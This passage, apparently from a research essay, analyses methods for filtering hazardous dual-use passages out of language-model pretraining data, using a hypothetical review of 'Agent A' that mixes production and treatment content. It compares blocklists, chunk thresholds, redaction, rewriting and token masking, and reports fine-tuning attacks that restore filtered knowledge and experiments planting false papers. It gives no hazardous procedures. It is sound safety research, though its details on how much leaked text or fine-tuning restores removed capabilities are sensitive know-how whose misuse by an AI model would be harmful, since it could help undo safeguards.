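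Labelling should start with written criteria that describe what a passage enables someone to do. Topic alone is a poor guide, since treatment and production share it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) offers a model from computer security. Experts rated requests to demonstrate a software flaw from 1 to 4, based on how much work would remain before an attacker could use a correct answer. A demonstration that only shows the flaw exists gets a 1, and one that carries out the attack gets a 4. The paper treats ratings of 1 and 2 as safe and 3 and 4 as risky.

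They also tested whether the scale was valid by giving two AI agents the demonstrations and asking for working attacks. With demonstrations rated 4, the first agent's successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, and the second's from 21 to 26. With demonstrations rated 3, the first agent's successes rose from 14 to 17 out of 24 tasks, and the second's from 11 to 18. The team saw a jump between levels 2 and 3, which supports drawing the line there.

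A similar scale for documents might run from a mention that a method exists, through an outline, to instructions someone could follow. Labellers could give a second score for protective value, so that a sentence useful for both purposes gets a high score on each. The developer can then decide which use takes priority and apply that decision everywhere. The criteria should also specify in advance how to label borderline text and cases known to mislead labellers, such as the synthesis of an antidote.

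The test set needs real mixed documents drawn from the corpus that the developer will filter. It should include reviews, patents and threat reports, along with purely protective documents on the same hazards. The choice of examples can considerably change how good a filter appears. When O'Brien and colleagues added Llama-labelled web documents to their evaluation set, the measured precision of the same blocklist fell from 58% to 44%. A developer who can't label passages throughout the training set should at least label them in the much smaller test set.

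Two experts should label each test document independently, because even experienced labellers often disagree. In a study by Saebo and colleagues, three labellers averaged more than five years of practical experience and had detailed guidelines, yet any two of them gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time. They agreed on whether a request was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.615. The labellers rated requests rather than documents, and the benchmark deliberately covers ambiguous cases, but so does a test set of mixed documents.

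Expert labelling is slow. *SciHazard* (2026) describes a set of 173 hazardous scientific questions, each paired with a model's response, that doctoral candidates in the matching fields labelled three times. Labelling took an average of 1.47 hours per sample, plus 0.62 hours for each round of quality checks. If two experts each labelled all 200 documents in a test set at 1.47 hours per document, they would spend about 590 hours in total. Long reviews might take longer, although the experts wouldn't have to check whether a model had invented its chemistry, as the *SciHazard* labellers did.

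The developer should keep a record of disagreements, with both original labels, the disputed passage, each expert's reason and the final decision. Several disputes of the same kind usually mean that the criteria need another sentence. Saebo and colleagues took the majority vote of their three experts, or the rounded average where there was no majority. If there are only two labellers, a third expert will have to settle disputes.

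The record also helps developers judge the classifier, because they can report its accuracy separately for documents on which the experts agreed and documents on which they disagreed. If two experts give the same label to only 82% of documents, a classifier that agrees with either expert on 82% of them is doing about as well as another expert would.

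## Filtering whole documents: keyword lists, chunk scores and thresholds

The simplest filters keep or delete each document as a whole, as Anthropic's filter and the one in *Deep Ignorance* do. These filters need little compute. Whether they keep a mixed document depends partly on the classifier's accuracy, but also on how they combine evidence, such as keywords and chunk scores, into a single decision.

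### The two stages of the *Deep Ignorance* filter

O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist followed by a classifier. To make the blocklist, they had Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 papers from the WMDP forget set and extract scientific keywords that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, Llama checked whether each keyword was relevant to biological risk on its own. They then kept only keywords for which forget papers accounted for at least 40% of occurrences in the labelled papers, which left 6,178.

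The first stage looks for these terms in every document. Documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training corpus, and the rest go to the second stage, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. ModernBERT can process 8,192 tokens at a time, so the filter cuts longer documents into chunks and scores each chunk between 0 and 1. If any chunk scores above the threshold, the filter removes the whole document.

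The 10,000-token review of Agent A would split into two chunks if the first filled the window. The first chunk would hold the history, the mechanism, the section on detection and nearly all of the section on treatment. The second would hold the last 208 tokens on treatment, the section on decontamination and the 600 tokens on production, a third of the chunk. If the second chunk scored high, the filter would delete both.

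Most documents never reach the classifier, which saves computation. The whole procedure, including Llama's labelling and rewriting, took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Running the classifier over the flagged pretraining documents accounted for about a quarter of that. At the same rate per document, scoring every pretraining document would have taken roughly 2.6% as much computation as training, or less if flagged documents are longer than average.

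A developer who can run the classifier on every document might prefer to skip the blocklist. If the classifier only sees documents that the blocklist flags, it can clear those flagged by mistake but can't catch any that the blocklist missed. For example, it would never score a patent that describes a hazardous procedure but uses only one listed term.

### Protective words on the blocklist

The team published a random sample of 100 blocklist terms, and several belong to protective work, including "inactivated vaccine", "virological surveillance", "clinical and serological follow-up" and the name of an HIV drug. A health agency bulletin that reported the results of virological surveillance and recommended an inactivated vaccine would contain two of these terms, so the blocklist alone would remove it.

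It isn't surprising that such terms passed the team's checks, since vaccines are relevant to biological risk and papers on dangerous viruses often mention them. The 40% rule is also fairly lenient. The training set had about four times as many harmless papers as forget papers, so a term could pass if it was only two to three times as common in the forget papers as in the harmless ones. A threshold that low can pick out a subject's vocabulary, but it can't separate terms for making a hazard from terms for treating it.

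One possible remedy, which nobody seems to have tested, is to require that at least one of the two terms come from a shorter list of production terms. This would keep the bulletin, but it might let through production content written in plain language.

Blocklists for other subjects face the same trade-off. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a blocklist for writing about AI systems in conflict with people, which includes terms such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". Its designers aimed to catch all 230 labelled examples of such writing while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list also catches documents on science, software, ecology and the military.

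### How much the filter removed

Used alone, the blocklist removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, about 34.5 million of 410 million. For the later training stage, which had a larger share of scientific papers, O'Brien and colleagues also used the classifier at two thresholds. The last column of the table is calculated from the one before it.

| Filter in the later stage | Documents removed | Share of flagged documents removed |
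|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 100% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | 4.96% | 53% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 2.02% | 22% |

The team used a threshold of 0.0105 for its main results, so a single chunk with a score just above 1% was enough to delete the whole document.

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, or about 11% of those the blocklist had flagged. Llama had also labelled about 11% of flagged web documents hazardous, though these may not be the same documents. In the later stage, lowering the threshold to 0.0105 removed about two and a half times as many, which suggests that the lower threshold removes considerably more than the labels would.

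The team trained and released a model with the 0.5 threshold but left it out of the paper's main comparisons. Including it would have shown whether the stricter settings were necessary. If that model showed as little knowledge of hazardous biology as the others, the blocklist alone would have removed about 30 million extra pretraining documents for no benefit. Other researchers could check this with the released model.

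A threshold means little without the classifier it belongs to. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.939, almost ninety times as high, but their classifier may give much higher scores to the same documents. Glarou and Jaggi avoided this problem by removing a fixed 20% of the tokens instead of setting a threshold. A fixed quota makes the loss predictable in size, but it removes the same amount however much hazardous text the corpus contains.

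### What 44% precision means

On a test set of 30,330 documents, the blocklist had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. These figures don't directly show how many harmless documents it flagged, but we can calculate that from the make-up of the test set:

1. The test set has 10,809 forget documents and 19,521 others.
2. With a recall of 98.21%, the blocklist flagged about 10,616 of the forget documents.
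3. With a precision of 44.02%, those 10,616 were 44.02% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 24,115 documents in total.
4. The remaining 13,499 flagged documents were harmless, and they make up about 69% of the 19,521.

We calculated this 69% ourselves; the team did not report it, and it does not apply to the whole corpus. The blocklist flagged only 8.42% of all pretraining documents, so it can't have flagged 69% of the harmless ones. The test set contains far more biology than the web does, and about a third of its harmless documents are web texts that the team sent to Llama because the blocklist had already flagged them. Those documents are all false alarms by construction.

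Without the Llama-labelled texts, the same calculation gives 53%. The remaining harmless documents are mostly general biology papers and rewritten versions of them, so this is a fairer estimate for such text. A blocklist that flags about one web document in twelve may therefore flag about half of harmless biology papers.

For ordinary web text, however, a precision of 44% is too high an estimate, because precision depends on how common forget documents are, and they make up over a third of the test set. Llama labelled a sample of the web documents that the blocklist flagged, and only 11% were labelled hazardous, a precision of about 11%. If the labels were right and the sample was typical, about 30 million of the 34.5 million documents removed from the pretraining corpus were harmless. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, acknowledge that the filter removed many benign documents.

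We also can't tell from the 98% recall how many hazardous web pages the blocklist missed because they used other words. The hazardous web texts in the test set were there only because the blocklist had flagged them, so its recall on those is 100% by construction. The other forget documents come from the same collection as the papers that supplied the blocklist's terms. To find out how many it missed, a developer would need to label a large sample of the documents it passed, since few of them will be hazardous.

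### Why long documents are more likely to go

Under the any-chunk rule, a long document gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each harmless chunk has a probability *p* of a false flag and the mistakes are independent. A harmless document of *n* chunks is then lost with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance of wrongly flagging a chunk, is 2% and each chunk has 500 tokens, a 10,000-token review has 20 chunks and a 33% chance of being wrongly removed. A 50,000-token textbook has 100 chunks and an 87% chance. Cutting the textbook's risk to 5% would require a classifier that wrongly flags only about one chunk in 2,000.

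These losses come on top of those from a one-match labelling rule, because here the document contains no hazardous passage at all.

In practice, mistakes within a book are correlated, because its chunks share a subject and a vocabulary. A classifier that wrongly flags one page on vaccines will probably flag the next one too. For the same average error rate, the filter therefore wrongly removes fewer books than the formula predicts. But the error rate will be higher for books on dangerous subjects, so a textbook on infectious disease may almost never pass even if many literature textbooks do.

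The blocklist has a similar bias because it counts terms without adjusting for document length. Suppose listed terms appear at random in harmless biology text, on average once every 5,000 tokens. A 500-token abstract then has about a 0.5% chance of containing two or more, and a 10,000-token review has a 59% chance.

O'Brien and colleagues probably saw little of this effect among the academic papers in their later training stage, because those papers averaged only about 370 tokens and most fitted into one chunk. A developer who trains on full papers and books would probably lose a larger share of the scientific text, even with the same blocklist and classifier.

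Larger chunks give the classifier fewer chances to make a mistake. With chunks of 8,192 tokens, the textbook has seven chunks instead of 100. But a short passage on production is then a smaller part of its chunk, and the classifier may miss it.

Because longer documents are more likely to be removed, counting documents can also understate how much text is lost. Imagine 100 harmless documents on antidotes, of which 90 are leaflets with one chunk and ten are reviews with 20 chunks. At a 2% error rate per chunk, the filter would remove about five documents on average, including about three reviews. Because the reviews are so much longer, this would remove 24% of the text. O'Brien and colleagues report removal rates as shares of documents, so the shares of text removed could be considerably higher.

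### Scoring by density

A filter can allow for length by measuring what fraction of a document is hazardous. Chen and colleagues' name-matching method did this, but they tested it only alongside their small classifier, so their results don't show how well it would work alone.

With chunk scores, a developer could choose to remove a document only if at least 10% of its chunks are flagged. The table shows how often different rules would remove a harmless document, again assuming independent mistakes and a 2% error rate.

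| Chunks in the document | Any chunk flagged | At least two flagged | At least 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% | 6% |
| 100 | 87% | 60% | under 0.01% |

Requiring two flagged chunks helps the review a lot but the textbook much less. The 10% rule protects both, because a few wrongly flagged chunks in a long book are no longer enough to get it deleted.

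Unfortunately, it also protects real production content. The Agent A review is 6% production content, so a filter that measured this share exactly and had a cut-off of 10% would keep the review and leak all 600 production tokens. Lowering the cut-off to 5% would stop the leak by deleting the review, but would also remove 9,400 other tokens, of which 5,900 are protective. No cut-off avoids both losses, because the filter can only keep or delete the whole review.

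Density scoring also misses the most production content in the longest documents. A 100,000-token textbook could contain a 9,000-token chapter on production and still fall below the 10% cut-off, although the chapter is fifteen times as long as the production section in the Agent A review. The filter would remove the same chapter if it were a separate file. Whether text is removed therefore depends partly on how the corpus is divided into documents, which is unrelated to how dangerous the text is.

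In practice the classifier also has to estimate the share, and small differences can change whether a document is removed. When the review is split into 500-token chunks, its production section fills the last chunk and the final 100 tokens of the one before. If the classifier flags both chunks, the review reaches 10% and is removed, but if it flags only the last one, the review scores 5% and is kept.

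A hybrid rule might work better. The filter could remove any document with at least one very high-scoring chunk and judge the others by their share of moderate-scoring chunks. This would remove the 9,000-token chapter if the classifier were confident about any part of it, but keep a long book with only a few moderate-scoring chunks. It would still remove the Agent A review if the production section were explicit enough.

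### Which way to err

Rathi and Radford warned that sufficiently large models might pick up dangerous capabilities from a small number of missed samples, which is the main reason to err toward removing too much. They also found that small increases in a classifier's error rate made filtering substantially less effective.

Research on factual recall gives some support to this worry. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Recall rose along an S-shaped curve with a weighted sum of the logarithms of model size and of how often the topic appeared in training. These two factors explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families. A larger model can therefore make up for seeing a topic less often.

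For example, a filter that catches 98% of the hazardous text leaves 2% in the corpus. If model size and frequency in the training data had equal weight, a model fifty times larger would recall as much from that 2% as the smaller model did from all of it. The weights are probably not equal, and recalling a reference is easier than reconstructing a method. But the result suggests that an amount of hazardous text too small to matter in a model with 7 billion parameters could matter in one with trillions.

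In experiments so far, though, filtering has become more effective as models get larger. Rathi and Radford found this in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing whole documents set back their largest model's medical learning about as much as cutting its training computation thirtyfold would have. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models will need more extensive filtering.

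We also don't know how much leaked text would be enough. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a filtered model of about one billion parameters on medical papers, it matched the unfiltered model's loss on similar papers after only about 100,000 tokens, which is as much text as the production sections of about 170 reviews like the one on Agent A. Shilov and colleagues filtered biology out of Wikipedia for a smaller model, which needed 85 million tokens to restore its loss on biology. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues had not caught up on hazardous-biology questions after 300 million tokens.

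The experiments differ in subject, model and measure, so the gap is hard to explain. The lowest figure probably overstates the danger from a leak, since Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate that worked fastest and gave the model the medical text all at once, whereas leaked passages would be scattered through a long training run. The model may also have matched the loss on medical papers partly by learning their style, which is easier than learning their facts.

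Another argument for strictness is that removing too much is easier to correct than removing too little. If a model answers questions about antidotes poorly, its developer can train it on more text about them, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that can explain synthesis. I think this is the strongest consideration for open-weight developers, provided they test for the missing knowledge before release.

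The first argument against using the blocklist alone is that its extra deletions didn't clearly make the model safer. In the later training stage, O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly twice as many documents with the blocklist alone as with the classifier at 0.0105. The model's average score on two versions of the hazardous-biology test was 29.9% with the blocklist alone and 30.4% with the classifier, and its MMLU scores were 43.2% and 44.8%. Differences this small could be due to chance. The team also replaced the documents the classifier removed with flagged ones that it had approved, which may have helped the model trained on them.

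Shilov and colleagues found something similar when they compared a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, with a broad one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. An attacker needed 85 million tokens to restore the model's biology knowledge after the narrow filter and 92 million after the broad one, only 8% more.

Rathi and Radford suggest that large models can tolerate aggressive filters, because such a filter removes nearly all of the forget set but leaves some of the retain set, and a large enough model can learn enough from what remains. They tested this by filtering tokens and found that stricter filters still reduced performance across the board. The argument is also weaker for protective text on rare hazards, because it depends on other documents covering the same material. The few documents that discuss a rare antidote are likely to be among the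 first removed, since they resemble the forget set most closely. If the best accounts are in reviews and textbooks, the any-chunk rule makes their loss even more likely.

Some of this conflict may be unavoidable. Anthropic has cautioned that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

A developer can at least make the trade-off explicit. Let *L* be the harm from keeping a hazardous document and *C* the cost of deleting a harmless one. If a score *s* is the true probability that a document is hazardous, deletion is worthwhile when *sL* is greater than (1 − *s*)*C*, which means when

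*s* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Read this way, a threshold of 0.0105 implies that a missed document is about 94 times as bad as a wrongly deleted one. Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 implies that a wrong deletion is about 15 times as bad as a miss. Classifier scores are rarely true probabilities, so neither team necessarily weighs the errors this way. But a developer who calibrated the scores could choose a ratio and defend it.

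Even when the classifier makes no mistake, a developer who filters a mixed document as a whole must either lose useful text or keep harmful text. Deleting the Agent A review loses 9,400 tokens to keep out 600, so it is worthwhile only if a token of production content does at least 16 times as much harm as an average token of the rest does good. That is easy to believe of detailed instructions that appear nowhere else, but much harder to believe of a short summary that cites a method without explaining it. A filter that scores only whole documents can treat these two cases differently only if its classifier can tell the passages apart. Long documents with only one or two flagged chunks are therefore the best candidates for removing passages instead of the whole document.

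## Filtering passages and tokens inside a document

A filter that works inside a document could remove the 600 production tokens from the Agent A review and keep the other 9,400 in the corpus. The options, from coarsest to finest, are cutting a whole section, redacting sentences, having a language model rewrite the document without its production content, and filtering single tokens. The finer methods can keep more protective text, but they need more detailed labels and many more decisions, each of which can be wrong.

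Nobody seems to have published a test of whether cutting, redaction or rewriting can remove the production content from hazardous scientific text while keeping the protective content. Rathi and Radford studied token filtering thoroughly, but on a distinction that is easier to draw than the one between treating exposure to an agent and producing that agent.

### Cutting sections and redacting sentences

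To cut a section, a program finds a heading, scores the text under it and, if the score is high, deletes everything up to the next heading. This works perfectly on the Agent A review, but in a real review it would miss any sentence about production that appears in another section. It would also leave the bibliography, and the titles of cited papers may show readers where to find the method.

Redaction removes individual sentences or phrases, so it can remove a stray sentence from anywhere in a document. Developers already redact other kinds of text before pretraining. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that removed or redacted unnecessary personal data and sexual content from a new model's corpus, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Production content lacks the recognisable form of much personal data, such as phone numbers, so the redacting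 program has to interpret a written rule.

*Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) shows one way to train such a program. It fine-tunes Phi-3.5, a small language model, on documents paired with redaction rules in plain language. The model learns to report whether a document contains sensitive text, identify the sensitive passages, give an explanation and produce a redacted version. A developer could use the labelling criteria as the rule, and experts could use the explanations to check doubtful cases.

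*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tests how well current models redact, using 514 texts from individuals, companies and governments and 187 security policies that specify what to remove. It lists 8,053 propositions that a reader could infer from the texts. A good redaction removes the propositions that a policy forbids and keeps the others. More advanced models could remove more of the forbidden propositions, but keeping the rest remained difficult.

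The benchmark covers confidential information rather than hazardous science, but its method would suit mixed documents. Experts could list what a reader can infer from a review, both about production and about treatment, then check which of those inferences are still possible after redaction. This is a better test than counting deleted words, because a reader can sometimes infer a redacted fact from the surrounding sentences.

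### Rewriting the document

Rewriting a document avoids visible gaps. The developer instructs a language model to rewrite the original without the production content, then trains on the new version instead.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes large-scale rewriting, though of harmful web text in general. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open-weight model, rephrased unsafe text to explain its risks, with the aim of making each sentence safe when read alone. The resulting dataset has over 100 billion tokens. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), Shao, Wang and colleagues had a model find toxic passages in raw training text and rewrite them without changing their meaning. They report that training on the rewritten text made models less toxic.

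Rewriting can often remove the toxicity from a sentence without changing its meaning. This does not work for a synthesis step, because the information itself is hazardous. A model that rewrites mixed documents would have to remove some facts completely and preserve others exactly.

In the closest experiment on hazardous science, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether teaching a model false information about biological threats would work better than filtering alone, and the result was negative. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two altered versions of the papers in the WMDP forget set. One contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the text radically and kept referring to high-school cell biology. They then mixed the altered papers into the later stage of training.

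The false papers seemed to slow fine-tuning attacks slightly on multiple-choice questions, but the team found no compelling evidence that they improved on filtering. Training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The team suspects that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the tests, and that rewriting each paper separately didn't produce a coherent set of false beliefs.

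This result shows that rewritten text can raise scores on a hazard test even when its hazardous facts are false. A developer who tests a rewritten corpus should therefore include a comparison model trained on rewritten harmless papers from the same field. The result doesn't show whether a model can remove production content and keep the rest, because the rewriting corrupted whole papers.

Rewriting can also introduce false statements about treatment, a risk that deletion mostly avoids. If the model changes the dose of an antidote, the sentence still reads well and no classifier for production content will flag it. To catch such errors, someone would have to compare the protective sections with the originals, at least for a sample.

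Rewriting documents takes a manageable amount of computation. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on one takes about six. Generating 100 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 7% as much computation as training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, or about twice that including reading the originals. Rewriting only the flagged documents would usually take much less.

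### Labelling single tokens

Rathi and Radford wanted to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping knowledge of biology. They needed a label for every token, and labeling by hand would be very slow, so they used a sparse autoencoder to produce the labels.

A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers called activations. Each number usually contributes to many ideas, so the list is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to convert this list into a longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, and to reconstruct the original from it. Because only a few of these entries, called latents, are active at a time, each one tends to match something a person can name, such as references to health.

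The pair used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, which reads the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B model. They labelled tokens in three steps:

1. One language model wrote a short description of what each latent responds to, and another judged whether the description was medical. After discarding unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical latents.
2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these latents responded to it unusually strongly, at least four standard deviations above their average.
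3. They added any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical latent, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified.

The third step extends the label from keywords to phrases. For example, "insert" and "the" are not medical by themselves, but the phrase "insert the catheter" is.

Running a model with nine billion parameters over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used these labels to train a classifier that needs less. Its training set had 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from academic papers and web pages. The classifier has to use the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. They therefore trained two small language models, one that processes text forwards and one backwards, and fitted a linear classifier to their combined activations.

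A pair with 122 million parameters in total outperformed a larger general model, ModernBERT-Large, which has 395 million parameters and which O'Brien and colleagues used to score chunks. The pair reached an F1 of 0.880 on web text, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large. The final, larger version of the pair reached 0.894.

### Masking tokens or replacing them

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering the flagged tokens. With loss masking, the tokens stay in the model's input, but its predictions of them don't count toward the training loss. With removal, the filter also replaces each flagged token in the input with a placeholder.

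Suppose a filter flags "insert the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch". Under loss masking, the model is not trained to predict those three words but can still use them to predict "before lunch". Under removal, blanks replace the three words, so the model has to predict "before lunch" without them.

Masking preserves the context, but the model can still learn about the masked content from its effect on the words that follow. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, count this as an advantage because they want models to recognise material such as toxic text without producing it. A developer filtering production content may want to prevent that understanding.

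Removal was harder to undo than loss masking. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker who fine-tuned on medical text to restore the medical loss needed about nine times as many tokens after removal as after document filtering, and about twice as many after loss masking.

### What token filtering removed

Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both token and document filtering to compare them fairly. They trained 521-million-parameter models on corpora with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out, then measured loss on medical and biological text. When both methods raised loss on medical text by the same amount, token filtering consistently raised loss on biological text less than document filtering did.

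A count of medical tokens in their corpus helps explain why. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so deleting the documents also removed a lot of other text. Medical tokens were also common outside the flagged documents. About 77% of all documents contained at least one, though only 37% were more than a tenth medical. This is the closest published figure to a count of mixed documents, but it measures how often medicine appears alongside other subjects, not how often treatment appears alongside production.

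The gap between the methods was largest in the 1.8-billion-parameter models. Token removal left the model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The 7,000 figure is uncertain because it seems to extrapolate beyond the trained models, the smallest of which took only about 900 times less computation than the largest. However, 7,000 is so far above 30 that this uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion that token removal had the larger effect.

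They also tested the largest models on questions, because loss on text may overstate how well a method works when it directly changes how the model learns to predict that text. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no visible effect in other subjects. On common health questions, a language model judged the token-filtered models' answers correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a rare form of poisoning often caused by food, the model trained with loss masking answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media could contribute.

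Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a developer can't expect the same result from filtering only the later stages.

Glarou and Jaggi later compared token removal with document filtering in models of up to about one billion parameters, and their results are less clearly in favour of token removal. In their largest model, token removal raised loss by 3.04 on medical questions and 1.01 on biology questions, compared with 1.27 and 0.44 for document filtering. Both methods therefore raised loss about three times as much on medical questions as on biology questions.

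This result doesn't contradict the earlier sweep, because the two filters were not adjusted to do equal damage to medicine. A document filter strict enough to raise medical loss by 3.04 might have done far more damage to biology. But the result does show that a particular token filter can damage a neighbouring subject more than a particular document filter does. Developers need to compare several thresholds before deciding that token filtering is better for their purposes.

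### Refusal after filtering

A model may still need to decline questions about a subject filtered from its training data. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model failed to learn the distinction and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

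The advantage therefore comes from replacing tokens, not from filtering in general. The likely explanation is that a model trained without medical text only has to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. In support of this, small filtered models recognised medical text about as well as an unfiltered one but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

This suggests a possible problem for mixed documents. If a filter removed much of the treatment text for Agent A along with the production content, both subjects would be unfamiliar to the model. Training it to refuse questions about production might then teach it to refuse questions about treatment too. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a developer could check by asking the trained model about antidotes.

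### Noisy and coarse labels

The classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. To see how much such errors matter, Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of its decisions before filtering. If a classifier has accuracy *a* and each decision has a probability *r* of being reversed, the new error rate is

1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*).

Reversing 5% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. The first few errors harmed the filter most, and further errors mattered less and less. Lowering the threshold can compensate for the errors if the model is large enough, but it also filters out more harmless text.

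Random reversals also remove less protective text than real mistakes would. A classifier for production content will probably make most of its false alarms on passages about treatment and detection, which use much of the same vocabulary. Two classifiers with the same error rate could therefore remove very different amounts of protective text.

Coarse labels worked surprisingly well. Instead of using the autoencoder, the pair had a language model label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token its sentence's or document's label. Token classifiers trained on these labels made only slightly worse filters, although the difference grew with model size. In another test, a larger token classifier trained on a weak classifier's labels outperformed that classifier, but document classifiers trained the same way did worse than the weak classifier that labelled their data.

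This is encouraging for subjects where no suitable autoencoder exists. Rathi and Radford warn that autoencoders for small models may lack the latents needed to label tokens in harder, more realistic domains. Separating production from treatment would require latents that respond to one and not the other, even in sentences about the same substance.

However, document labels probably worked for medicine because many documents are clearly medical or clearly not. A label on a whole mixed document doesn't show whether the treatment or the production content is hazardous. Sentence labels would avoid most of this confusion, and they take experts much less work to produce than token labels.

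### Removing medicine is a different problem

These experiments show that a token filter can separate neighbouring fields, but not that it can separate treatment from production of the same agent. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the field to remove because they couldn't train models large enough to test dangerous abilities, and their forget set explicitly included symptoms, diagnoses and treatments. The text they removed was therefore largely the kind that a filter for mixed documents needs to keep.

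Medicine and biology are also easier to separate because their subjects differ. Clinical text mentions patients, doses and hospitals, while much of biology is about plants, animals and cells. The production and treatment sections of the Agent A review, by contrast, are about the same substance and may both discuss its structure, stability and reactions. To separate them, a classifier would have to recognise what a passage enables someone to do, which is harder than recognising its subject.

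The pair acknowledge this difficulty and caution that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, because what matters is how the model behaves towards its users, not what it knows. They also call filtering a blunt instrument, since their classifier looks for tokens related to a subject, which may not be the tokens that give a model its abilities. They still consider it the safer option while other safeguards remain weak. For closed models, they suggest giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one.

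I think the results justify trying token filters on mixed documents, but the figure of 7,000 shouldn't be used to argue that such a filter would work. Researchers could settle the matter by labeling production and treatment passages about the same harmless substances, such as dyes or food additives, filtering only the production passages, and testing the model on both. Nobody would then have to handle hazardous text.

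### A token filter on the Agent A review

Suppose a token filter flags 90% of production tokens and wrongly flags 5% of all other tokens. These rates are assumptions, and fairly optimistic ones, since the medical classifier made more errors on an easier task. Applied to the review, the filter gives the following result:

| Content | Tokens | Removed | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 600 | 540 | 60 |
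| Protective | 5,900 | 295 | 5,605 |
| Background | 3,500 | 175 | 3,325 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,010 | 8,990 |

The filter removes 540 of the 600 production tokens and 470 of the 9,400 other tokens. It removes less than one other token for each production token, while deleting the whole review would remove nearly 16. Its precision is still only 53% because the review has far more harmless tokens than hazardous ones.

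Run on a whole corpus of 500 billion tokens, the token filter would wrongly remove about 25 billion harmless ones. It would be better to run it only on documents already flagged by a filter that uses less compute. If these were 8.42% of the corpus, as with the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist, and of average length, the loss would drop to about 2 billion tokens.

The effect on the review also depends on where the errors fall. If the false positives were scattered at random, a harmless sentence of 25 tokens would have a 72% chance of losing at least one token, so about 270 of the 376 harmless sentences would be incomplete. If the same 470 tokens formed complete sentences, only about 19 sentences would be missing. The production tokens left in may also be 60 scattered words from which a reader learns nothing, or two or three complete sentences.

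One simple remedy is to remove a whole sentence if more than half of its tokens are flagged, and otherwise keep all of it. If errors were scattered randomly, this would correct nearly all false positives and false negatives. Real errors cluster, so the improvement would be smaller, and a sentence that mixes treatment or detection content with synthesis content would still be kept or removed whole. But the filter would no longer delete stray tokens from sentences that are otherwise fine.

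### Gaps, broken context and shared facts

A model can sometimes infer hidden text from what follows. If a filter hides the word "yeast" in a bread recipe, a later instruction to wait for the dough to rise reveals it. Authors also repeat important facts. If the filter catches each mention independently with a probability of 90%, it has a 27% chance of missing at least one mention of a fact that appears three times in a document, and a 65% chance if the fact appears ten times.

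A mention that survives filtering may teach the model more than its length suggests. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models to rewrite emails, some of which contained a made-up four-digit code. When the code was visible in the original email, the model could copy it into the new version and hardly memorised it, even after many repetitions. When the code was blanked out in the original but still present in the new version, the model had to predict it from the surrounding details and could often recall it later.

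A filter could create the second situation by accident. If it replaces the first mention of a fact with a placeholder and misses the next, the model has to predict the fact without an earlier mention to copy, and may memorise it. Under loss masking, the first mention would still be there to copy, so the model might memorise less. This is an inference from fine-tuning experiments on codes, and it is contrary to the medical results, where removal kept out more knowledge than masking. Still, the possibility gives developers a reason to search a document for other mentions of whatever they hide.

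Broken context can also damage protective text. Suppose a review warns that an antidote is dangerous for patients exposed to Agent A, and the filter hides the agent's name. The model then learns that the antidote is dangerous but not for whom. Deleting words without leaving a placeholder is worse. If the filter wrongly deletes "not" from "do not rinse with hot water", the remaining words give the opposite advice and look normal. A placeholder would mark the sentence as incomplete, and loss masking would leave the sentence intact.

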